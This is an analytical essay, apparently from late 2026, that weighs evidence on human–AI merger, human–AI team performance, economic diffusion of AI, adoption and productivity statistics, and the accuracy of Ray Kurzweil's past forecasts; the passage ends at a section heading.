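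Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, rejects this goal. They distinguish technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would turn people into something else. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud. Torres thinks uploaded minds would be different enough from us to be a new species, and that the owners of the computers would decide who could join. On this view, a merger wouldn't save humanity from replacement, because the new species would replace us.

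That is a serious objection to uploading, and it applies partly to Kurzweil's cloud-connected brains. It applies much less to the weak merger, because people can use a chatbot without getting any closer to having their brains scanned. Torres connects the two by arguing that everyday AI makes people accept the digitization of everything. Using chatbots may change attitudes in this way, but it doesn't reduce the technical obstacles to joining brains to computers.

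Torres also sees the merge in students who hand their thinking over to AI. Torres asked a class of 350 whether anyone knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. The practice may be less common than that suggests. If only one student in twenty had done this, and each student knew the habits of 22 classmates, about two-thirds would know of a case. Torres adds that losing access to AI might feel to these students like a reversible form of brain damage. But students who pay someone to write their essays would also be in trouble if the writer quit, and nobody would say they had merged with the writer.

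Several of Torres's other examples, including AI companions and AI bands, involve software that takes another person's place. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly says of Altman's essay that close friendship with a chatbot doesn't sound like a true merge.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people and AI were becoming a single, more capable system, the pair should outperform either one alone, which researchers call synergy. Augmentation is easier to achieve because it only requires the person to do better with AI than without it.

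*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (synergy). In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which does the same for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. Both reviews use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

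| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The newer review found that generative AI hasn't brought synergy on average, although the 2024 review had suggested that it might. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, reports that the losses in the 2024 analysis disappeared when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2024 review also found a small gain of 0.19 in tasks where people create something, compared with a loss of 0.27 in tasks where they choose between options, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

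A likely reason comes from the 2024 data. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at a task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the review, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

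Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a person can overrule it. Overruling a mistake adds a correct answer and overruling a correct answer removes one, so the pair beats the AI alone only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. Since only 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, the ones the person overrules must be over five times as likely as average to be mistakes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be over fifty times as likely. As AI improves, a person with the final say on every case will find it harder to improve on the AI's answers.

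The person's judgment is also less useful if it repeats the AI's mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may share errors because both rely on the same literature and data. A scientist who has read the same flawed papers as an AI doesn't provide an independent check on its work.

People and AI may do better together when they handle different parts of a task. In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work in this way showed more augmentation and more synergy. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is a promising idea more than a finding.

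Experiments may also underestimate what practice can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers from the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten papers told people which answers had been right. Where people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, synergy averaged +0.3, compared with −0.31 where they received explanations alone. The positive figure is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and no study varied only the feedback. Still, people plausibly need to see an AI fail before they learn when to distrust it. People at work get far more practice than these participants did, but many, such as managers choosing whom to hire, rarely find out whether the option they rejected was better.

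The 2026 review has other limitations. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also tilts the comparison slightly against the pair, because the higher score may be partly luck. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Newer models could increase the loss as easily as reduce it, because they would raise the standard that the pair has to beat.

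### Lost skills and supervision

These experiments measure how well people perform while they have access to the AI. If AI became part of a person's thinking, its effect on the rest of their mind would also matter.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment on how chatbots affect learning, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

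Experienced professionals may also lose skills after they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

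Research on thinking skills is more mixed. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomized study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays roughly as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to plan and monitor their work. The paper also cites studies in which AI had small to medium benefits for higher-order thinking. As with the mathematics students, the result seems to depend on whether people use AI to get answers or to question and revise their own.

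Delegating work to AI agents may weaken the skills people need to supervise them. Supervisors would be most useful in cases unfamiliar to the AI. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI on such cases, in three difficult tasks, did no better than the AI alone.

Another difficulty is that supervisors can check AI agents' work thoroughly only by giving up much of the time the agents save. In the 2026 review, agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, starting from more than 15,000 records. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company checked another 30. The second AI found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained such an error, a random sample of 30 papers would still miss all the errors about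 4% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a sanity check and say that larger independent audits are necessary.

### Three relations under one word

"Merger" can refer to a person using a tool that extends their abilities, a team of people and AI systems, or AI that does the work without the person. One way to tell these apart is to imagine removing either the person or the AI.

| Relation | If the AI is gone | If the person is gone |
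|---|---|---|
| A person with a tool | the person does the work less well | the work stops |
| A team | the others struggle to do its part | the others struggle to do their part |
| AI that does the work alone | the work stops | the work continues |

Theories of mind apply to only part of this table. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that the extended-mind theory is about what belongs to one person's thinking, while the theory of distributed cognition is about how a group of people and tools shares the work. Neither theory gives much reason to call it a merger when the person has nothing left to do. If a student has AI write a paper and the teacher has AI grade it, which Torres says already happens, both become less involved without either person's mind growing.

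In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. But Anthropic's estimates of Claude's growing share of its research suggest that AI companies are moving from using AI as a tool toward delegating work to it. This shift is far from complete, since people still set the goals and lead most of the work. Mostly, people and AI now work in teams, with the AI working alone for longer and longer stretches. This evidence comes from companies that are unusually eager to use AI, so it may not describe other workplaces.

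In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect teams to remain central. All three work with a research group at Google. They think the picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

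They also cite their own finding that reasoning models trained only to get correct answers began to produce something like a debate between several points of view. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in changing combinations they call "centaurs". They want developers to work as hard on institutions for these agents, with rules and roles like those of a court, as on the agents themselves.

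Their first point is persuasive, and the growth model of AI research also describes a rising number of researchers rather than a single mind that keeps getting smarter. But an explosion can be social without including people. If a model can stage a debate by itself, and an agent can copy itself and divide a task among the copies, AI systems can supply much of the society on their own. People would still contribute different experience, which is valuable if copies of one model share the same blind spots. However, a trillion agents would be 125 for every person alive, and nobody could follow the work of more than a few of them.

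Evans and colleagues write that people remain "in the loop", but whether they do depends on what organizations choose. A company that cares only about results has a reason to keep people on tasks they do better than AI, and on separate parts of larger projects. Based on the experiments so far, it also has a reason to remove people from tasks that AI does better alone, unless the law requires a human decision or someone has to answer for mistakes.

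## From capable systems to changes in the economy

Companies may save money by handing tasks to AI without the whole economy growing noticeably faster. Large gains in machine intelligence lead to large changes elsewhere only after several further steps, most of which involve people, materials or waiting.

A new drug goes through nearly all of these steps. A drug company must first adopt an AI and organize its laboratories to use what it produces. The AI might then design a promising molecule in an afternoon, but chemists still have to make it, and researchers have to test it on animals and people. Trials in people often take more than six years. A regulator then reviews the results, a factory makes the drug in bulk, and doctors prescribe it once they trust it. Even if the design step is hundreds of times faster, patients wait almost as long as before. A better spam filter skips most of these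 steps and can reach a billion people within weeks.

Reorganizing work around an invention can take decades, even when anyone can buy it. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. AI might shorten this delay, since it can help plan the reorganization, but managers still have to agree to it.

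Trust depends on how a system performs in use. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the hospital they studied, the program missed two-thirds of the cases.

### Two tasks, one of them a hundred times faster

In a hypothetical office of 20 people, each report takes an hour to write and an hour to check, so ten writers and ten checkers finish ten reports an hour. Then AI makes writing a hundred times faster. If everyone keeps the same job, the writers can produce 1,000 drafts an hour, but the office still finishes only ten reports. If nearly all the writers become checkers, it finishes 19.8 an hour. Another hundredfold speedup in writing would raise that only to 19.998.

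The same example shows how a long period of little change could end abruptly. If AI then made checking ten times faster as well, the office would finish about 182 reports an hour.

Real tasks can often replace one another to some extent, so the gain depends on their elasticity of substitution. If both tasks matter equally and one becomes a hundred times more productive, the standard formula is

output = (½ × 100^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

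and output starts at 1. (When the elasticity is exactly 1, output is the square root of 100.)

| Elasticity | Output after a hundredfold speedup | Output if the faster task became unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 16.7 | no limit |

Software is a good place to look for this effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

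| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage that needs more human judgment. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more code can hardly replace careful review.

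The study also covers four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. A 30% rise in releases is still large by the standards of most industries, but it is much smaller than lines of code alone would have led someone to expect.

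### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. His 2017 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (revised and published in a journal in 2021) defines the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years.

He points out that cheaper computing doesn't have to speed up growth, because people can't eat electronic output, and production also needs labor, energy and materials, which he calls "stuff". In one of his examples, an economy makes only information, where productivity rises quickly, and handicrafts, where it hardly rises. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, people spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts as information gets cheaper, and overall growth slows to the rate in handicrafts. If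 it is above 1, spending shifts toward information, and overall growth approaches the faster rate in information.

A singularity requires an elasticity above 1 in production, not just in what people buy. Information capital, such as computers and software, can then replace labor and help produce more information capital. Once it does nearly all the work, the growth rate of output is

h + s × c × e^(ht)

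where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people invest, c is a constant and t is time in years. Output therefore follows a double exponential, like computing power in Kurzweil's model.

In Nordhaus's simulation, where information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Wages also rise extremely fast, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

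He then listed six signs that would appear in US data if such a process were under way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes three of them among its 12 indicators and explains why it dropped the others.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | unclear, close to 1 | dropped: too hard to keep up to date |
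| Productivity growth rises | no | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes, slowly | strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | no | dropped: could go either way |
| Information's share of capital rises | yes, slowly | mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity grows in ways the statistics miss | no | dropped: too hard to measure |

Nordhaus estimated from the two positive results that the singularity was about a century or more away. Stanford rates six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. It finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

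Even the two strong results are weaker than they sound. The Stanford team compares each series with a range around its 2010 level, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The team chose this method because lasting trends are part of what it wants to detect. But both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began well before modern AI.

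Capital's share has risen further since July. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labor received 53% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. That leaves 47% for capital. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. Capital's share would take another 70 years to reach that level at the rate he measured, just under half a point a year. To reach it by the end of 2030, the share would have to rise by about eight points a year.

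These tests would miss a singularity that starts with a sudden breakthrough, because nothing unusual would appear in the data beforehand. They also depend on Nordhaus's choice of model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calls it a good standard, though far from the only possible model, and asks readers for a simple singularity model that fits the data better. The tests are good evidence that an economic singularity hadn't begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2030.

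### Normal technology or explosive growth

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect slow change. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the innovation that turns those methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt the products. Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are an invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people adapt to having software made just for them.

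"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the stages between new AI methods and their widespread use each have their own pace, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't speed up adoption. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, the paper predicts that use will lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can spread. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods, so they are of little help in judging the later stages. The paper also counts electricity and the Internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

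On the explosive-growth view, AI differs from electricity because it could remove the need for labor. If a country doubled its machines today without adding workers, many of the machines would sit idle. If machines could do all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Researchers at Stanford explain that growth would then be exponential even if technology did not improve, and faster than exponential if it kept improving.

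Supporters of this view can answer the electricity comparison with an example from Nordhaus. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none means the supply of pilots no longer limits output. Earlier inventions also created new tasks for people, but a superintelligent machine could learn the new tasks faster than they appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. A model that could do every job would still have to be turned into a reliable product, and organizations would have to adopt it.

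Both sides can accept the office example, but they disagree about how long checking will stay slow and whether AI can do the adapting that people had to do for earlier inventions. For the years to 2030, the slower view seems stronger, because explosive growth requires machines to do the physical work of building more machines. One of Stanford's indicators measures how close the electronics industry is to this by tracing spending on electronics back through the supply chain and calculating the share that pays for capital instead of labor. That share would be 100% if machines made machines without any paid work, but it is flat or slightly falling.

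### Smith's local singularities

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that whether an intelligence explosion will happen is the wrong question to debate.

He first argues that the answer would change little. If an explosion is possible, halving the pace of AI progress might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks nobody could arrange the complete halt needed to prevent it, and that AI safety research couldn't keep up once the explosion started. This understates the value of the delay, because moving the date from 2032 to 2037 would roughly double the time people have left to prepare.

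His other argument is that ordinary progress may be just as dramatic. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He also doesn't expect smooth gains in AI to bring smooth gains in output. Companies adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises rapidly and soon levels off. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and says studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines have found this pattern in productivity.

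This is a useful correction to both sides, since change can be abrupt in one industry without showing up in the national figures. But the effect on the whole economy depends on how close together these changes come. Suppose AI doubles productivity in every industry, one after another. If the jumps are spread over 50 years, they add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. If they all happen within five years, they add about 15 points a year, not far below Nordhaus's threshold. An intelligence explosion would make AI more likely to become useful in many industries at once, so the question Smith wants to set aside still matters to the one he prefers.

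### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It will reach about 60% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising at that rate, or about 73% if it follows an S-curve. Either would be fast for a new technology, though many firms would still not be using AI.

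Other surveys give much higher figures, because they count different businesses and different kinds of use.

| Source | Businesses covered | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | all US employers | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US employers with at least 250 staff | 40.7% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US firms in the payment company's index | over 50% |
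| Executive survey, winter 2025–26 | about 6,000 firms in four countries | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | graduates of its small-business program | 86% |

The Ramp figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which warns that the figure leaves out free tools and doesn't measure how much people use AI. Adoption is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

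Measured AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Reported use among large firms rose from about 12% under the old question to about 30% under the new one, mostly because of the wording, and then to about 41% with the wording unchanged. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an Economist article published in Mint, had used the old series to argue that adoption was stalling, which the newer results contradict. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, suggest that the new name made little difference.

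Many of these firms use AI only lightly. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of the businesses had fully built AI into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

### Productivity and jobs

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and it rose 2.1% over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI may explain some of the improvement, but the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT was released. At 2.2% a year, output per hour takes about 32 years to double.

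Economists disagree about whether AI has started to show up in the productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", though several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly, put 2025 growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent pattern resembles 2009, when employers cut hours faster than output fell, rather than the 1990s, when output growth sped up. The third quarter of 2026 fits the 1990s pattern, since output rose at a 3.7% rate while hours hardly changed. But if the harvest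 phase had begun in 2025, productivity growth in the following year should have been higher than 2.1%.

Executives report even smaller effects. The executive survey in the table, summarized in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), found that 89% of firms saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% saw none on employment. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% and reduce employment by a total of 0.7% over the next three years. They answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so they may have underestimated AI's effects.

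An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but it did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Firms can cause this gap just by hiring fewer beginners, and their managers might still report that AI hasn't affected jobs.

### Revenue and mathematics

AI companies' sales are the best economic evidence of rapid change. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's figure was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, and annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year instead of adding up the year's actual sales.

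If the reports are right, the two companies together have revenue of about $135 billion a year, less than half of one percent of US output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $11 trillion in late 2030, more than a third of current US output. So by then either this growth will have slowed a great deal or AI will be obvious in the national statistics. Revenue also overstates AI's effect on the economy so far, because some customers are startups spending investors' money, and others may be paying for trials they will later drop.

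Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. That month OpenAI also claimed a result on Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who treats the problem as solved and says the AI needed only 88 hours.

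Mathematicians will take longer to judge the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication to see whether they accept a proof, so it can't confirm this one before late 2028. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

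Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could practice on thousands of problems with checkable answers. If most of these results hold up, mathematics is a clear case of explosive change in one field. But a proof needs no factory, clinical trial or permit, so mathematics avoids nearly all the steps that slow change elsewhere. Engineers have designed aircraft for decades using approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof about smooth solutions wouldn't by itself make a new aircraft quicker to build.

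## How singularity forecasts have turned out

AI exceeded most expectations in mathematics within about a year, but singularity forecasts cover far more than one field, and some of their dates have passed. Kurzweil has the longest record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Graders, including Kurzweil himself, have rated its predictions for 2009 from 30% to 94% accurate.

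### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's predictions score highest when he grades them himself. In his full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published in October 2010, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%.

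Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted Kurzweil's predictions graded by people with no stake in the result. He first graded ten random predictions himself and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Five out of ten is compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so he recruited nine volunteers to grade 172 predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported that 42% of their grades were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, who worked separately, the figures were 30% and 57%.

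These percentages are shares of individual grades, so a prediction that five people graded counts five times. To check whether the busiest volunteers had distorted the result, Armstrong recalculated it with equal weight for each volunteer, and it hardly changed.

The three counts also divide the book differently. The journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that early that year Kurzweil had found 108 predictions in the book and claimed success on 102 of them, or 94%. By October Kurzweil counted 147, and Armstrong later counted 172. How a grader splits the text into predictions affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Graded as one prediction, this is wrong, but graded as two, it scores one out of two, because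 local roads did stay mostly conventional.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the volunteer graders might not have known how far some technologies had spread. That is Kurzweil's best defense, and someone could test it by showing the graders his evidence and asking them to grade again. But much of his evidence is about what his words meant, and the graders have as good a claim to be right about that as he does.

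### How wording decides the grade

The table compares Kurzweil's grades for five of his predictions with a literal reading of what he wrote.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation software creates most text and is far more accurate than human transcribers | partially correct | false |
| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | essentially correct | false |
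| Many flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller | essentially correct | false |
| Cables are disappearing | correct | true, but by no stated amount |
| Bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease | correct | unproven |

Kurzweil forecast that people would dictate most text in 2009, but he accepts that most still typed. His forecast about the software's accuracy was also premature, since software matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls only in about 2016. He was right that people would still use keyboards, but that was easy to predict. He gives himself partial credit because good dictation apps for phones appeared in December 2009, which shows that the technology existed but not that people used it for most text.

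Kurzweil tries to reach a dozen computers by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset, then adding the printer and pointing out that many devices contain more than one processor. Even then he gets only "close to a dozen". As evidence for the bird-sized weapons, he cites an unarmed observation drone with a 4.5-foot wingspan and smaller machines that were still in development.

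"Cables are disappearing" is harder to grade. Kurzweil notes that he didn't say they would already be gone, and wireless devices had become more common. But a reader in 1999 would probably have expected few cables by 2009. If any reduction counts, the prediction was almost certain to come true.

Kurzweil's medical prediction was that bioengineering would reduce the toll from diseases such as heart disease and cancer. US deaths from heart disease fell from about 260 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211 in 2006, and cancer deaths fell from 201 to 178 between 1999 and 2007. Kurzweil credits better imaging and drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure. He counts only some of those drugs as early bioengineering, and he expected the new genetic cancer drugs to affect the statistics only after 2007. His evidence therefore shows that death rates fell, but not that bioengineering was the reason.

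It is useful to ask, as Rennie does, whether a prediction was already true when its author made it. In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be so small that people would wear them or build them into their surroundings. If smartphones fulfill this prediction, it was already true in 2005, when many people in the audience probably had one. Rennie also doubts that Kurzweil's best-known success, his 1990 forecast of a public computer network, was very original. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

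Kurzweil fairly complains that some of his critics list a few errors and ignore his other predictions. Grading every prediction avoids that problem but still yields an accuracy rate about half the one he claims.

### A worse record for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers, most of whom graded the full list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the grades were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. In total, 24% were true or weakly true and 67% were false or weakly false.

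The graders disagreed moderately. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation of the grades for each prediction, which is zero if everyone agrees and two if half the graders choose "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, compared with 1.4 if the grades had been spread evenly over all five options. Everyone agreed on only five predictions, and rated all five false. These predictions concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that people could mistake for someone in the room.

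The graders disagreed most about whether students' lack of a computer was now rarely an issue. The answer depends on what counts as rare and which students are considered. Some statements were too obscure to grade with confidence. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, a reader asks what Kurzweil meant by saying that employees' own learning would complicate an employment issue.

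Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue was rated highest. The prediction rated second was a better forecast. In 1999, he predicted that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record nearly everything they did. That forecast was specific and unwelcome at the time, and it describes 2019 well.

Different graders and a different way of dividing the text may explain part of the fall from 42% to 24%, but a gap this large suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts get worse over longer periods. No single delay fits his record, because some of his AI forecasts were roughly on time while others are nowhere near coming true. Some of his readers still think he predicted the right events but the wrong dates. On that view, his human-level AI would come in 2039 instead of 2029 if everything he predicted in 1999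 arrives ten years late, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expected.

### Bad compared with what?

In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which an admirer had cited as proof of the 86% figure, and found that 7% were accurate. That is about a sixth of the score from Armstrong's volunteers, but the two are hard to compare. Luu graded a different list by himself, and the predictions that people put in an encyclopedia may well be bolder than average.

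Luu's comparison with other forecasters is more informative, since he graded them all himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%. Luu found that the good forecasters knew their subject in detail, while the poor ones applied one big idea to every subject and seldom studied their mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated the recent speed-up in computer performance at a time when chip engineers widely expected it to end, for reasons that undergraduates were learning in class. Luu admits that he took the famous futurists from an existing list but chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

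Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended futurists the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had commissioned a review of predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's was poor, and concluded that the evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The review didn't cover Kurzweil, but the argument applies to him. A forecaster who is right a third of the time about specific, surprising events decades away would be much more useful than one who is right 90% of the time about things everybody expects.

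Nobody has a good way to measure how surprising these predictions were. Armstrong says that even a 30% success rate is far better than chance, but when a commenter asked what the chance rate was, he replied that the predictions were too varied to give one. One remedy would be to give half the graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "most portable computers have keyboards". If the acceptance rates for the two versions add up to well over 100%, the wording is so loose that graders will accept almost anything.

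### Computing, gadgets, medicine and the merger

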